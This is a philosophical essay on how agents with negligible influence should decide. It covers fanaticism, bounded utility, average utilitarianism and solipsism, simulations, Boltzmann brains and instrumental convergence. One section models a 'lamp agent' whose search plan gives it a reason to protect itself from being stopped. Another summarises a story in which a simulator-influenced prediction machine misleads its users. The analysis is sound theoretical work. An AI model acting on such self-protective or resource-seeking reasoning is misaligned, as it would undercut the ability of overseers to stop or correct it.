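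Wilkinson replies that the new rule would need a margin of error too. If we may ignore probabilities below ε, we may ignore those below 2ε, and then those below 3ε, until we may ignore everything. This is an objection to a fixed cut-off, but Smith seems to prefer a flexible one, set below the probability of the least likely outcome when a gamble has finitely many outcomes. With that version, the lamp agent wouldn't ignore the open world, because it faces only two outcomes.

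Bradley Monton bases his argument on the fact that we only live once. Someone who took the same long shot billions of times could expect the wins to make up for the losses, but a human life is too short for that. Wilkinson finds this fairly plausible for choices about one's own life, but less plausible in ethics, because a great many people take long shots on the world's behalf and some of them will succeed.

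Even if Monton is right, his argument is a reason not to give something up for a very small chance of success. A lamp agent with a single button gives up nothing by pressing it, because pressing has a very small chance of achieving something and waiting has none.

### Sums that never settle

An agent that takes every probability seriously can run into trouble of another kind if there is no limit to how good or bad things can get. Imagine a machine that tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If the first head comes on toss n, the agent gains 2ⁿ units of utility if n is odd and loses 2ⁿ if n is even. The probability of stopping on toss n is 1/2ⁿ, so the expected utility is

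(1/2 × 2) − (1/4 × 4) + (1/8 × 8) − (1/16 × 16) + … = 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + …

The gamble has no expected utility, because the running total of its terms alternates between 1 and 0 forever. Bracketing the terms as (1 − 1) + (1 − 1) + … seems to give 0, but bracketing them as 1 + (−1 + 1) + (−1 + 1) + … seems to give 1.

If pressing the lamp agent's button has a one-in-a-million chance of starting this machine, the terms shrink to 0.000001 and −0.000001, but their sum still doesn't settle on a value, so pressing has no expected utility either. Waiting has an expected utility of 0. Neither act has a higher expected utility than the other, so the usual advice permits both. The same is true for any positive probability, however small.

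Comparing acts world by world eliminates some of these cases. If the same coin flip determines the same gains and losses whatever the agent does, they cancel. But if only one act risks starting the machine, or if each act starts a machine with its own coin, they don't.

Beckstead and Thomas show that no rule can have every property we would want from one that agrees with expected utility in ordinary cases and also ranks these gambles sensibly. They start from the *St Petersburg gamble*, which offers a 1/2 chance of 2 units of utility, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8 and so on. Each possible prize adds 1 to the expected utility, so the total is infinite, although every prize is finite. Whatever prize someone wins, they would therefore gladly swap it for a new ticket.

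The general result doesn't rely on expected utility. A view is *reckless* if, for any sure payoff and any positive probability, there is some finite prize so large that having that probability of winning it is better than the sure payoff. Someone with such a view can choose prizes x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, each so large that a 1/2ⁿ chance of xₙ is better than a guarantee of the prize before it. A single gamble can then include all of these prizes, with a 1/2ⁿ chance of each xₙ. For every n, this gamble is at least as good as a 1/2ⁿ chance of xₙ alone, because it pays as much or more whatever happens. So it is better than a guarantee of any one of its prizes.

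If a gamble is better than every possible outcome of another, it ought to be the better gamble. This gamble is better than every one of its own possible outcomes, so by that principle it is better than itself. A reckless view must therefore give up that principle, transitivity, or the principle that a gamble is at least as good as another if its outcome is at least as good whatever happens.

Results about infinite worlds are similar. It seems that making everyone better off should make a world better, and that only the number of people at each level of happiness should matter, not who they are. These principles conflict in a world with exactly one person at each whole-number level, positive and negative. If everyone moves up by one level, everyone is better off, but there is still exactly one person at each level.

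Tarsney and Wilkinson cite another result, that no ranking of infinite worlds can have all of these features: it covers every pair of worlds, it can be stated explicitly, making everyone better off always counts as an improvement, and swapping finitely many people's welfare levels makes no difference. A ranking with the other three features must therefore leave some pairs of worlds unranked. But it can still rank other pairs, and none of these results prevents an agent from ranking pressing a button that might light some lamps and has no drawbacks above doing nothing.

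### Is a tiny chance always worth taking?

The lamp agent gives up nothing by pressing, so it needn't be a fanatic to press. Fanaticism matters when the agent has to sacrifice something. Wilkinson defines fanaticism as the claim that for any probability ε above zero and any finite value v, some finite value V is large enough that a chance ε of V is better than v for certain.

His main example is a choice between two ways to give $2,000 to charity. We could buy bednets, which he stipulates would certainly save one person from malaria. Or we could fund research into positronium, an exotic form of matter that might let minds run on computers in the extremely distant future. The donation has a tiny chance of making the research succeed and bringing infinitely many blissful lives into existence. If we maximise the expected total number of lives, we should fund the research even if that chance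 is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ and the bednets would save a billion people.

*Pascal's mugging*, a thought experiment Bostrom published in 2009, makes the same sort of reasoning look foolish. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to come back with something worth vastly more. Pascal doesn't believe him, so the mugger keeps raising the offer until the expected value favours handing over the wallet.

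Pascal can reasonably trust the mugger less as the promised reward grows. If his probability that the mugger will deliver N units is never more than 1/N, the expected gain never exceeds one unit, however large N gets. This may be a good way to deal with muggers, but it works only if Pascal's probabilities do fall that fast, and fanaticism is a claim about what he should do if they don't.

Wilkinson argues that rejecting fanaticism is worse than accepting it. His simplest argument requires transitivity and the premise that a large enough increase in the prize can always make up for some slight proportional cut in its probability (*Minimal Tradeoffs*). Saving 10¹⁰ lives with probability 0.999999 seems better than saving one life for certain, and saving vastly more with probability 0.999999² seems better again. After about 21 million such steps, the chance of saving anybody is below one in a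 billion, yet by transitivity this gamble is better than saving one life for certain. Wilkinson concedes that a critic may be willing to reject Minimal Tradeoffs. The critic would then have to accept that at some point no prize makes up for even a minute drop in probability, which is odd, but perhaps less odd than fanaticism.

His further argument for someone who takes this way out uses *Scale Independence*, the premise that multiplying all the values in two gambles by the same positive number doesn't change which is better. Suppose that one life for certain is at least as good as a one-in-a-billion chance of any prize, and consider a smaller benefit, such as curing one headache.

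If a one-in-a-billion chance of a big enough prize beats the headache cure, the critic violates Scale Independence, because multiplying the values on both sides until the cure is worth as much as a life reverses her verdict. If no such chance beats the cure or any smaller benefit, she must accept a conclusion that Wilkinson finds even more absurd. However close together we require two probabilities to be, there is some pair for which a tiny amount of value at the higher probability is at least as good as an astronomical amount at the lower one.

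The best reply is probably to reject Scale Independence for large amounts. Wilkinson allows that a hundredth apple can be worth less than the first, but says that a unit of value is always worth one unit. That is convincing if we already know how much value each outcome contains. But in expected utility theory the numbers represent an agent's preferences among gambles. If its utility function is bounded, multiplying by a large enough number asks for more utility than any outcome could have, so some of the scaled-up gambles can't exist. Someone who thinks a thousand lives are exactly a thousand times as valuable as one can't give this reply, but the lamp agent can. (A bounded utility function also makes an agent's choices depend on how much value there is elsewhere, which matters in large worlds.)

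Wilkinson's last argument involves uncertainty about the distant past. Suppose you add up value over all of history and are very unsure how much the ancient Indus Valley contributed. Suppose also that your uncertainty follows a Cauchy distribution, which is bell-shaped but gives far more probability to extreme values than the usual bell curve. If the distribution is wide enough, you are more likely to reach any given total with the long shot than with the sure thing.

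Suppose an agent must choose between a sure gain v and a long shot with a chance ε of an enormous prize, and the rest of the total value follows a Cauchy distribution with a scale of v/ε. The sure gain raises the chance that the total reaches the middle of that distribution by roughly 0.32ε. The long shot raises it by about 0.5ε, because half the time the total would otherwise have fallen short. If the prize is large enough, the long shot also gives a better chance of reaching every other level. So the agent should prefer the long shot, even if it rejects fanaticism.

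But suppose you could spend years excavating the Indus Valley and find out exactly how much value it contained. Wilkinson assumes that adding a known amount to every outcome doesn't affect which option is better. So whatever you found, you would go back to thinking that the long shot is no better than the sure thing. Wilkinson regards it as deeply irrational that you know this in advance, yet have to prefer the long shot until you've excavated.

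Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, examines this argument together with a related one from Beckstead and Thomas about distant places and times. A serious difficulty is that fanatics can end up in the same position. Suppose a fanatic holds a ticket for a St Petersburg gamble and can pay a small fee to exchange it for a ticket to an independent one. She knows that once she learns what her ticket has won, she will wish she had made the exchange, because any finite prize is worth less than a fresh gamble. But the two tickets are exactly alike, so paying to exchange them now would be silly. If it is irrational to disagree with what you know you will think later, then fanatics can be irrational too.

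### Reckless, timid or intransitive

Beckstead and Thomas argue that every available view has some unattractive feature, and they don't take a side. In their story, you are dying and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that is good for ten years with probability 0.999, then keeps offering trades that each multiply the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 trades you hold a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, with less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and you die that night.

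Beckstead and Thomas call you *reckless* if you think each ticket is better than the one before and the last is therefore better than the first. They call you *timid* if at some point you refuse a trade no matter how many years the devil adds. If you think each ticket is better than the one before but the last isn't better than the first, your ranking isn't transitive.

A defender of recklessness can say that nobody has reliable intuitions about numbers like 10⁵⁰·⁰⁰⁰. Wilkinson makes a similar point about small probabilities. In one study he cites, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of one in a hundred as on evidence with a rate of one in a million. We should therefore be wary of our reactions, though mistakes about a chance of one in a hundred are weak evidence about how to treat a chance of one in 10²¹.

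Recklessness also doesn't help with infinite payoffs. If a chance of some huge finite payoff is better than a guaranteed one, the same chance of an infinite payoff must be better too. So a reckless agent prefers any positive chance of an infinite payoff to any guaranteed finite payoff, which brings back Bostrom's worry about the million human species.

Timidity has drawbacks too. Suppose a raffle gives a 0.1 chance of saving 1,000 lives. Someone offers to change the prize so that it saves 10,000 lives 99 per cent of the time and 999 lives otherwise. That looks like an obvious improvement, and so does then changing the figures to 100,000 and 998. After a thousand such changes, winning saves 10¹⁰⁰³ lives 99 per cent of the time and nobody otherwise. Timid people must sometimes reject a change of this kind, even though, if they win, it would very probably save vastly more lives and at worst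 save one fewer.

With a bounded utility function, this is because extra lives eventually add almost nothing. A timid agent can reply that extra lives should add almost nothing once one has nearly as much as one could want. I find that reply easier to accept for lamps than for lives, but an agent that values only lamps has no reason to share anyone's intuitions about lives.

If you give up transitivity, you can approve of every trade without approving of the final ticket. But suppose you also think a sure year is better than a nearly worthless chance of 10⁵⁰·⁰⁰⁰ years. If the devil lays out all the tickets and asks you to take one, each ticket before the last is worse than the next, and the last is worse than the first. If you may only choose a ticket that no other ticket beats, you can't choose any of them.

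## Which worlds settle what such an agent does?

The lamp agent has an easy choice as long as pressing its button doesn't require giving anything up. Suppose it gets a second, red button, which lights three lamps in the closed world and none in the open one, and it can press only one button. Pressing the old button still gains one lamp in expectation, but pressing the red one gains 0.999 × 3 = 2.997, so the agent presses the red one. If the old button could light 5,000 lamps in the open world, pressing it would gain 5 lamps in expectation, and the agent would choose it even though it would almost certainly light nothing.

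A world's weight in the decision is therefore its probability times the agent's influence there:

weight(w) = p(w) × I(w)

An agent with two possible acts adds up the weights of the worlds that favor each act and chooses the act with the larger sum, as with the gardener's seedlings. If it has more than two acts, it can compare them in pairs, using the difference between those two acts instead of its full influence. A world that is a million times less probable than another has the same weight if the agent has a million times as much influence in it.

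An agent that can hardly affect what it values may act for the sake of worlds that it almost certainly isn't in. Which worlds these are depends on what it values, and they differ surprisingly widely among the cases in the literature.

### The chance that nobody else exists

An average utilitarian can barely change the average welfare of everyone who ever lives, unless nobody else exists. *Solipsism* is the hypothesis that only she exists and that she is imagining everybody else. Tarsney (2021) argues in *Average Utilitarianism Implies Solipsistic Egoism* that even a minute chance of solipsism can determine what she ought to do. He credits Caspar Oesterheld with noticing the problem earlier, in the 2017 blog post *The average utilitarian's solipsism wager*.

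In Tarsney's example, Ava gives solipsism a probability of one in a billion and believes that the world contains 10¹⁸ beings with welfare if solipsism is false. She can take one unit of welfare for herself or give a thousand others a thousand units each. The table shows how much each act raises average welfare.

| | Others exist | Only Ava exists | Expected rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give to others | 10⁻¹² | 0 | about 10⁻¹² |
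| Take one unit | 10⁻¹⁸ | 1 | about 10⁻⁹ |

Giving almost certainly does a million times more good, but taking the unit has a thousand times the expected value.

We can work out how much Ava would have to achieve for others before giving was the better choice. Let s be her credence in solipsism, N the number of beings if it is false, and B the total number of units she could give. Giving is better than taking one unit if

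(1 − s) × B/N > (1 − s) × 1/N + s × 1

Multiplying both sides by N/(1 − s) gives

B > 1 + Ns/(1 − s)

If s is one in a billion and N is 100 billion, roughly the number of humans who have ever lived, the threshold is 101 units. With Ava's 10¹⁸ beings, it is about a billion. Tarsney also gives a less cautious estimate of 5 × 10²² vertebrates over the last 500 million years, which raises the threshold to about 50 trillion.

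Ava could escape by being more confident that other people exist, but for the threshold to fall to 2, her credence in solipsism would have to be around 10⁻¹⁸. Tarsney thinks any credence below 10⁻⁹ is overconfident about metaphysics. He gives the commonsense view of the world a probability of at most 0.9, and he would put at most nine tenths of the remainder on possibilities nobody has thought of. That leaves at least 0.01 for the unusual hypotheses people have thought of, and he doubts that thousands of them are as plausible as solipsism.

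This estimate is rough. A critic who says that our feel for probabilities is useless at this scale would still have to defend a number many orders of magnitude smaller, which presumably requires a better feel for them. Tarsney also asked people on social media for their estimates, and the median of the precise answers was 0.01, though he calls the survey extremely unscientific.

Some related views give solipsism less weight. One adds up the average welfare at each moment instead of averaging over whole lives, so N is the number of beings alive now. With 10¹³ vertebrates, the threshold falls to about 10,000. Under *variable value* views, extra happy lives are very valuable when few beings exist and nearly worthless when many do. On the version Tarsney works through, with 10²² beings, an agent should still give her own interests at least 10,000 times as much weight as anyone else's.

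Ignoring small probabilities would deal with solipsism, but not with less extreme cases. Suppose an average utilitarian is 99 per cent sure that the universe will eventually contain 10⁵⁰ beings, and thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that it will contain only 10²⁰. A unit of welfare changes the average 10³⁰ times as much in the smaller universe, so that universe gets about 10²⁸ times the weight in the agent's decisions, and its probability of 1 per cent is too high for any sensible cut-off to exclude.

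She could also change how she handles risk. The philosopher Teruji Thomas has suggested dividing expected total welfare by expected population, which stops small worlds from taking over. Tarsney objects that this can favour an option that is worse whatever happens. Consider a fair coin toss and these two options:

- The first yields one person with welfare 10 on heads and nine people with welfare 20 on tails.
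- The second yields nine people with welfare 11 on heads and one person with welfare 21 on tails.

The second has the higher average either way, but Thomas's rule gives the first a value of (10 + 180)/(1 + 9) = 19 and the second a value of (99 + 21)/(9 + 1) = 12.

According to Tarsney, average utilitarians must either give up their view, find a special decision theory for it, or accept that the best way to improve the world is to be selfish. If Ava accepts the last of these, she is a counterexample to the claim that agents with almost no influence do nothing, because she would look after herself, and do so for an impartial reason.

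### Is your existence evidence that others exist?

Ava's credence in solipsism stays at one in a billion in these calculations, however many other beings there might be. She could argue that her own existence is evidence for a populous world, because such a world has more beings she might have been.

Philosophers disagree about whether this is good evidence. Armstrong (2011) sets out two popular positions in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*. Suppose a machine tosses a fair coin, then creates one person in a room if the coin lands heads, or two people in identical rooms if it lands tails. You wake up in such a room.

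- On the *self-sampling assumption*, you keep the ordinary probability for each world and then treat yourself as a random pick from the relevant observers in it. The probability of heads is 1/2.
- On the *self-indication assumption*, you reason as if you were a random pick from all the observers who might exist. You might be the person created after heads or either of the two created after tails, so the probability of heads is 1/3.

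The second assumption would help Ava a lot. Suppose s is her credence in solipsism before she takes her existence into account. Self-indication multiplies each world's probability by the number of observers in it, so the odds of solipsism change from s : (1 − s) to s : (1 − s)N. The threshold for helping others becomes

B > 1 + N × s/[(1 − s)N] = 1 + s/(1 − s)

N cancels out of a world's weight because Ava's influence is N times smaller in a world with N beings, but her existence makes that world N times more probable. If s is one in a billion, she should help others whenever they would gain more than about 1.000000001 units, which is nearly what a total utilitarian would do.

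The cancellation is exact only if the beings counted in the average are also counted as observers Ava might have been. Suppose Ava's evidence shows that she is human, and that a solitary being would be human too. If the average covers 5 × 10²² vertebrates but only 10¹¹ of them are human, self-indication multiplies by 10¹¹ while the average still divides by 5 × 10²². The threshold is then 1 + (5 × 10¹¹ × 10⁻⁹) = 501, which is far below 50 trillion but still not impartial.

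Anyone who gives this reply also has to defend extraordinary confidence that solipsism is false. With 10¹⁸ observers, a credence of 10⁻⁹ in solipsism falls to 10⁻²⁷, while Tarsney already considers 10⁻⁹ a lower limit. Self-indication implies similar confidence about physics. In a thought experiment of Bostrom's, a *presumptuous philosopher* tells physicists not to bother testing two rival theories, because one implies a trillion times as many observers and is therefore a trillion times more likely. If they ran the experiment and the result favoured the other theory by a million to one, he would still consider the first a million times more likely.

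If the philosopher gives any probability to a world with infinitely many observers, he becomes practically certain that he is in such a world. An average utilitarian in that world can't change the average at all. In *Is Many Likelier than Few?*, Ćirković finds several arguments for self-indication flawed or inconclusive, so Ava shouldn't rely on self-indication too heavily.

Armstrong prefers to look for the right decision without choosing between the two assumptions. He uses the probabilities an outsider would give and asks what the agent values. Suppose everyone the coin machine creates can buy a ticket that pays £1 on tails, and all of them decide alike. At a price of x pounds, a total utilitarian expects ½ × (−x) + ½ × 2(1 − x), so she pays up to 67p. An average utilitarian gives tails the same probability but averages the gains instead of adding them, so she expects ½ × (−x) + ½ × (1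 − x) and pays only up to 50p.

Applied to Ava, this approach gives the populous world extra weight only if other people there choose as she does. If k people do, the threshold is 1 + Ns/[(1 − s)k], so she needs a lot of company. (Whether an agent should count such correlated choices is itself disputed, though MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues, in *The Evidentialist’s Wager*, argue that even altruists who doubt it should often act as if it were true.)

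### Small effects can still have a clear order

Suppose Ava sets solipsism aside and is sure that she lives in a populous world. Her acts now have tiny effects on average welfare, but she can still rank them. She'll rank them much as someone who adds up welfare would, according to *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (Tarsney and Thomas, 2024).

Their result concerns choices made against a large *background population*, which is the part of the population that is the same whatever the agent does. Suppose it contains Z beings with an average welfare of c. Another n beings make up the part that depends on the choice. Then

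average of everyone = c + S/(Z + n)

where S is the sum, over those n beings, of each one's welfare minus c. When Z is much larger than n, the denominator is almost the same for every option, so the option with the highest S also has the highest average. Ranking options by S is a view in its own right, called *critical-level utilitarianism*, on which adding a life makes the world better if its welfare is above the critical level c. If c is 0, this is simply total utilitarianism.

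For example, suppose an average utilitarian can either raise the welfare of ten billion people from 1 to 2, or leave them at 1 and add 100 billion people with a welfare of 1.5. If nobody else exists, the averages are 2 and about 1.45, so she should improve the existing lives. But if there are also ten billion background beings with an average welfare of 0, the averages are 1 and about 1.33, so she should add the new people. Her choice changes when the background population reaches about 4.3 billion.

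The real background population is probably far larger. Tarsney and Thomas estimate that at least 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals have lived since the dinosaurs died out. If their average welfare is 0, improving the existing lives raises the overall average to about 0.00000003, and adding the new people raises it to about 0.00000024. Both numbers are tiny, but the second is eight times the first, so an agent that only compares its options would still choose to add the new people.

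The background population can also change how much an average utilitarian cares about the long term. In one of Tarsney and Thomas's calculations, ten billion people are alive with an average welfare of 1, and a catastrophe with a probability of 0.5 would prevent 10¹⁷ future lives with an average welfare of 2. They ask how much present welfare would be worth giving up for a small reduction in that probability. The table gives the rate of exchange, assuming the background population has an average welfare of 0.

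| View and background population | Welfare per living person worth giving up, per unit of probability |
|---|---|
| Average, no background | 2 |
| Average, 10¹³ beings | about 4,000 |
| Average, 10²⁰ beings | about 20 million |
| Critical-level, any number | 20 million |

At the highest rate, reducing the risk by one in a billion is worth 0.02 units of welfare from every living person. With no background population, the same reduction is worth only 0.000000002 units.

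Tarsney and Thomas argue that the background population stays large on most plausible weightings, even if a mouse counts for less than a person, as some people insist it should. If each mammal counts as a fiftieth of a person, the population is still around 10¹⁶. Weighting by lifespan and number of cortical neurons reduces it to about 10¹³, a thousand times the present human population.

An average utilitarian could instead ignore everything she can't affect and count only beings in her own future. That would make what she values much easier to affect, but it leads agents with the same values to work against each other. Suppose a first planner chooses between creating one early life with welfare 0 and one later life with welfare −1. After the early life would have ended, a second planner adds either three lives with welfare 5 or one with welfare 6.

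If the first planner chooses the early life, the second ignores it and adds the single life at 6, for an average of 3 by the first planner's count. If the first planner chooses the miserable later life, the second has to count it and adds the three lives at 5, for an average of 3.5. So the first planner chooses the miserable life. Both planners would have preferred the early life followed by the three lives at 5 to this outcome, since that averages 3.75 by the first planner's count and 5 by the second's.

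Tarsney and Thomas prove similar results for variable value views and for several egalitarian views. Many of the egalitarian views come to resemble *prioritarianism*, which adds up welfare but gives more weight to gains for the worse off. The main exception is a view that ranks everyone from worst off to best off and gives each person a fixed fraction of the weight of the person ranked just below. If enough other people have a welfare of 100, adding two people at 99 is better on this view than adding one at 98 and one at 1,000.

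None of this lets Ava ignore solipsistic worlds. For risky choices, the theorem requires a large background population in every world to which the agent gives any probability, and a solipsistic world doesn't have one. If Ava is sure that the world is populous, she ranks her acts much as a critical-level utilitarian does, but otherwise the small worlds can still outweigh the rest.

### Bounded utility when a lot already exists

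An agent with bounded utility faces a similar problem. Suppose its utility depends on total welfare W according to

U(W) = W/(K + |W|)

where K is the total at which utility is halfway to its ceiling of 1. When W is positive, one more unit of welfare raises utility by about K/(K + W)². The gain is never zero, so if the agent knows the totals it ranks them exactly as an unbounded agent would. But the gain is much smaller in worlds that already contain a lot of welfare.

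Let K be a billion. In a solipsistic world with a total near 0, an extra unit adds about 10⁻⁹ to utility. In a populous world with a total of 10¹⁵, it adds about 10⁻²¹, a trillion times less. If the agent gives solipsism a probability of one in a billion, the solipsistic world has about a thousand times the weight of the populous one. Helping others is then better than the agent taking one unit for itself only if they gain more than about 1,001 units.

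A comment in the forum thread *concerns with difference making risk aversion* argues that the most natural bounded utility functions will tend to be far too egoistic in practice, because we are more certain of our own existence than of other people's, and because a difference to a populous universe matters much less if that universe's value is near either bound. The comment adds that it would be surprising if the good and bad in such a universe cancelled out to a value near 0.

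If they did cancel, an extra unit would count for as much there as in the solipsistic world, and the egoism would disappear. The agent might also have a utility function on which a large world gets near the ceiling only if it contains very little suffering. But if this is because utility depends on the proportion of lives that go well, each life counts for less as the population grows, and the agent is in the same position as Ava.

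The agent could choose a larger K. If K is 10¹⁸ and the total is 10¹⁵, an extra unit is worth nearly the same in both worlds, so the agent is nearly impartial. According to the comment, fitting the bound to one's beliefs about the population "seems like motivated reasoning". This K would also be too small if the agent later learned that the total was 10²⁴, and its threshold would go back up to about 1,001.

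Bounded utility can also make distant, unalterable facts matter to ordinary gambles, as Beckstead and Thomas point out. Suppose K is a billion again, and the agent can have one unit of welfare for certain or a 10⁻¹⁰ chance of 10¹² units. If nothing else exists, the long shot is worth about a tenth as much as the sure thing, because the prize brings the agent almost to its maximum utility. If the universe already contains 10¹⁵ units, the prize is small by comparison, so the utility it adds is almost proportional to its size, and the long shot is worth about 100 times as much as the sure thing. The agent might therefore need to know how the ancient Egyptians fared before deciding whether to gamble, and it should take the long shot if they did well enough.

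### Simulations and Boltzmann brains

If an agent cares about total welfare without any bound, large worlds usually have the most weight in its decisions. This matters for the *simulation hypothesis*, on which our world is a computer program that another civilisation is running. If such programs are common, the agent may think it is probably inside one, but it can still have good reason to act as if it weren't.

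Suppose an agent thinks that each unsimulated decision like its own has a million simulated counterparts, each in a short program containing a single mind. In the unsimulated world, which the literature calls *base reality*, the decision affects a billion lives. In a simulation it affects one. The probability of being in base reality is about one in a million, so the decision affects about 1,000 lives there when weighted by probability, compared with just under one in all the simulations together. The agent should therefore do what is best in base reality, even though it is almost certainly in a simulation.

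*“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case* illustrates the danger of attending only to the probabilities. In its story, people build an honest prediction machine and ask whether their president will be happier in ten years if they go to war with some aliens or give in to the aliens' unjust demands. War would turn out better by ordinary reasoning. But the machine's calculations suggest that it is in one of many simulations that take little compute to run, and that the simulators prefer the aliens' values and will show it a satisfied president only if it recommends giving in. It therefore predicts that giving in will satisfy the president.

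The prediction might be well calibrated, because it would be right in all those simulations, but people in base reality lose planets by following it. They asked only which observation was more likely, when they wanted to know which choice was better, giving more weight to the situations where more depended on it. The machine's probabilities also differed from those of the people it advised. It calculated that it was probably alone in a tiny simulation, whereas a farmer on the border could reasonably doubt that anyone would simulate his life in detail just to influence a machine.

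The same post describes a more ordinary bet. Someone thinks there is a decent chance that they are in a short simulation that will end with a message in the sky thanking them for their work. A friend offers them a $100 bet on whether the message will appear. They should refuse to bet that it will, because winnings would be useless in a world about to end, and the $100 they would lose if no message appeared could do some good.

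Base reality has more weight only if its stakes exceed those in a simulation by a larger factor than the odds against being in base reality. The post suggests that they often do, because a civilisation that keeps its planets can run millions of simulations on them, while a simulated one controls only the resources its simulators allow it. But a simulation in a huge universe might itself be enormous, or the simulators might change their own world because of what they see. Such simulations deserve weight too, though the post gives them relatively little because the universes running them are larger still.

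The answer depends on what the agent values. A selfish agent that wants a pleasant afternoon may have as much influence over it in a simulation as outside one, so only the probabilities matter, and it should plan for being simulated. The post has no good answer for selfish agents, and suggests that they work out what they mean by selfishness. For Ava, being the only mind in a simulation differs from solipsism because the simulators and everyone else in their universe also exist, so her effect on the average is still minute.

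*Boltzmann brains* are brains that random fluctuations might keep producing after the universe runs out of usable energy. They would have false memories and usually fall apart almost at once, but they might vastly outnumber ordinary brains. So an agent might worry that it is probably one of them and that its plans are pointless.

If the agent cares only about lasting effects on the world, it can ignore the possibility that it is a Boltzmann brain when deciding what to do. A Boltzmann brain achieves nothing whatever it decides, so this possibility doesn't affect which choice is best, just as the lamp agent's closed world doesn't. Even if the probability of being a Boltzmann brain is 0.999999, the agent should choose what is best in the remaining 0.000001. This argument is more secure than the one about simulations because it needs no estimate of how much larger the stakes are elsewhere. It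 fails only if the agent is completely certain that it is a Boltzmann brain.

But an agent that also values its experiences from moment to moment can affect something it values even if it is a Boltzmann brain. Suppose it can spend the next second enjoying a happy memory, which is worth 1 unit whether or not it is a Boltzmann brain, or starting work that will be worth 100 units next week, but only if the agent survives to finish it. If the probability that it is a Boltzmann brain is above 0.99, it should enjoy the memory.

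## Would such an agent seek information and resources?

So far the lamp agent has only had to choose which button to press. But an agent with a remote chance of getting what it wants may do better to improve that chance before it acts. The woman with one try at a four-digit padlock has one chance in 10,000 of opening it. If the first digit is written on a scrap of paper somewhere in the house, she should look for the paper before trying the lock, because knowing that digit would raise her chance to one in 1,000.

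### A year's search for a better switch

Suppose the lamp agent has just enough charge to work one switch once. It can press its button now, with a 0.001 chance of lighting 1,000 lamps. Or it can spend a year looking for other switches, which would give it a 0.01 chance of having a working one at the end. The search carries a 5 per cent risk that somebody stops the agent for good before it has pressed anything. The expected numbers of lamps are:

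- Pressing now: 0.001 × 1,000 = 1
- Searching first: 0.95 × 0.01 × 1,000 = 9.5

So the agent should search. Searching would be worth 10 lamps without the risk, so removing the risk adds 0.5 lamps. The agent therefore has a reason to protect itself, although it places no value on its own survival.

If p is the chance of success now, q the chance after an uninterrupted search and r the risk of being stopped, searching is better when

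(1 − r) × q > p

The agent should accept any risk below 1 − p/q, which here is 90 per cent. Agents that start with better buttons should be more cautious. The table shows the largest risk each should take for the same improvement of 0.009.

| Chance now | Chance after searching | Largest risk worth taking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.010 | 90% |
| 0.1 | 0.109 | about 8% |
| 0.5 | 0.509 | about 1.8% |
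| 0.9 | 0.909 | about 1% |

The agent with hardly any influence takes the biggest risks, because it has the least to lose.

This holds even if the agent values the thousandth lamp less than the first. Every plan ends with either 1,000 lamps or none, so an agent that prefers 1,000 to none picks the plan with the higher chance of 1,000, even if its utility is bounded. Changing the unit makes no difference either. Ignoring small probabilities wouldn't necessarily stop the agent from acting. With a cut-off of 0.005, it would ignore the button but still search, because the search has a 0.0095 chance of success.

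Other assumptions matter more. There has to be enough to find, because if a year's search raised the chance only to 0.00105, pressing at once would be slightly better. The agent must also value next year's lamps at least about a tenth as much as today's. And if the search uses up anything else the agent values, that must be worth no more to it than the 8.5 lamps it gains by searching first.

Finally, the agent must have nothing to lose by being stopped except its chance. If 200 lamps are already burning and whoever stops the agent will put them out, the risk of being stopped carries an expected loss of 0.05 × 200 = 10 lamps, and the agent should press its button instead.

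Information is worth having only if it could change what the agent does. If the button were the only switch there would ever be, and pressing it had no downside, the agent would have no use for a test of whether the button worked, because it would lose nothing by pressing a broken one.

### Different goals, similar means

*Instrumental convergence* is the claim that agents with very different goals would pursue some of the same means. Arbital's reference article of that name imagines a traveller who finds giant metal pipes and superconducting cables on a distant planet. She doesn't know whether the builders wanted cars or computers, but she can guess that somebody built the cables for a purpose, since almost any large project has to move energy.

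According to Arbital, an agent would use every joule it could get if, for every plan, there were a better plan that used one more joule. Even an agent that only wants a button to stay pressed may meet this condition. If its chance of success is already 0.999, it could use the energy of another star to raise the chance to 0.9999.

The condition can hold even when success is unlikely. An agent with a 0.001 chance of success has a reason to get more energy if that would raise the chance to 0.0011. The football fan has no such reason if she is certain that nothing can change last night's score. An agent with a modest goal and a built-in aversion to large side effects might not have one either, though Arbital treats this as a special case that somebody would have to design on purpose.

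Even if searching would be useful, the lamp agent should do it only if no other plan is better. A $20,000 plane ticket would get you to San Francisco, but you wouldn't buy it if someone else were selling one for $400. The agent can also search without being curious, just as people can buy plane tickets without enjoying it.

In his well-known statement of the thesis, Bostrom claims that certain things would help agents with a wide range of goals, and that many agents are therefore likely to pursue them. The philosopher Gallow argues in *Instrumental Divergence* that the second claim doesn't follow from the first. Being a billionaire might help Gallow achieve his own ends, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money, and he might fail anyway.

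The search example avoids this mistake because it compares the whole plan, including the risk, with pressing at once. But it concerns one agent whose goal we know. Instrumental convergence is supposed to let us predict what agents will do when we don't know their goals.

### What if we draw the desires at random?

Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, about whose desires we know nothing. He represents them by giving each world a random number for how well it satisfies her, on three conditions:

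- The expected number is the same for every world.
- The number is as likely to be a given amount above that expectation as below it.
- Learning the number for some worlds tells us nothing about the numbers for others.

He proves that, for any two acts in a one-off decision, Sia is equally likely to prefer either one. So without knowing more about her, we shouldn't expect her to prefer gathering resources to dancing.

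With three or more acts, some may still be more likely than others to have the highest expected utility. Gallow shows that if the random numbers follow a normal distribution, and no two acts could lead to the same world, Sia is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. The expected utility of an act that might lead to many different worlds averages many random numbers, so it tends to be close to the middle. A more predictable act is more likely to have a very high or very low expected utility, and so is more likely to be the best.

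This bias may be small. In Gallow's illustration, three acts have chances of about 38, 33 and 29 per cent of being chosen. He also proves that with n acts, each has a chance of at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, which is 25 per cent for three. An act can also be more likely than each alternative and still be unlikely. For example, people asked to pick a number up to a billion probably won't say 500,000,000, even though they are more likely to say it than 456,034.

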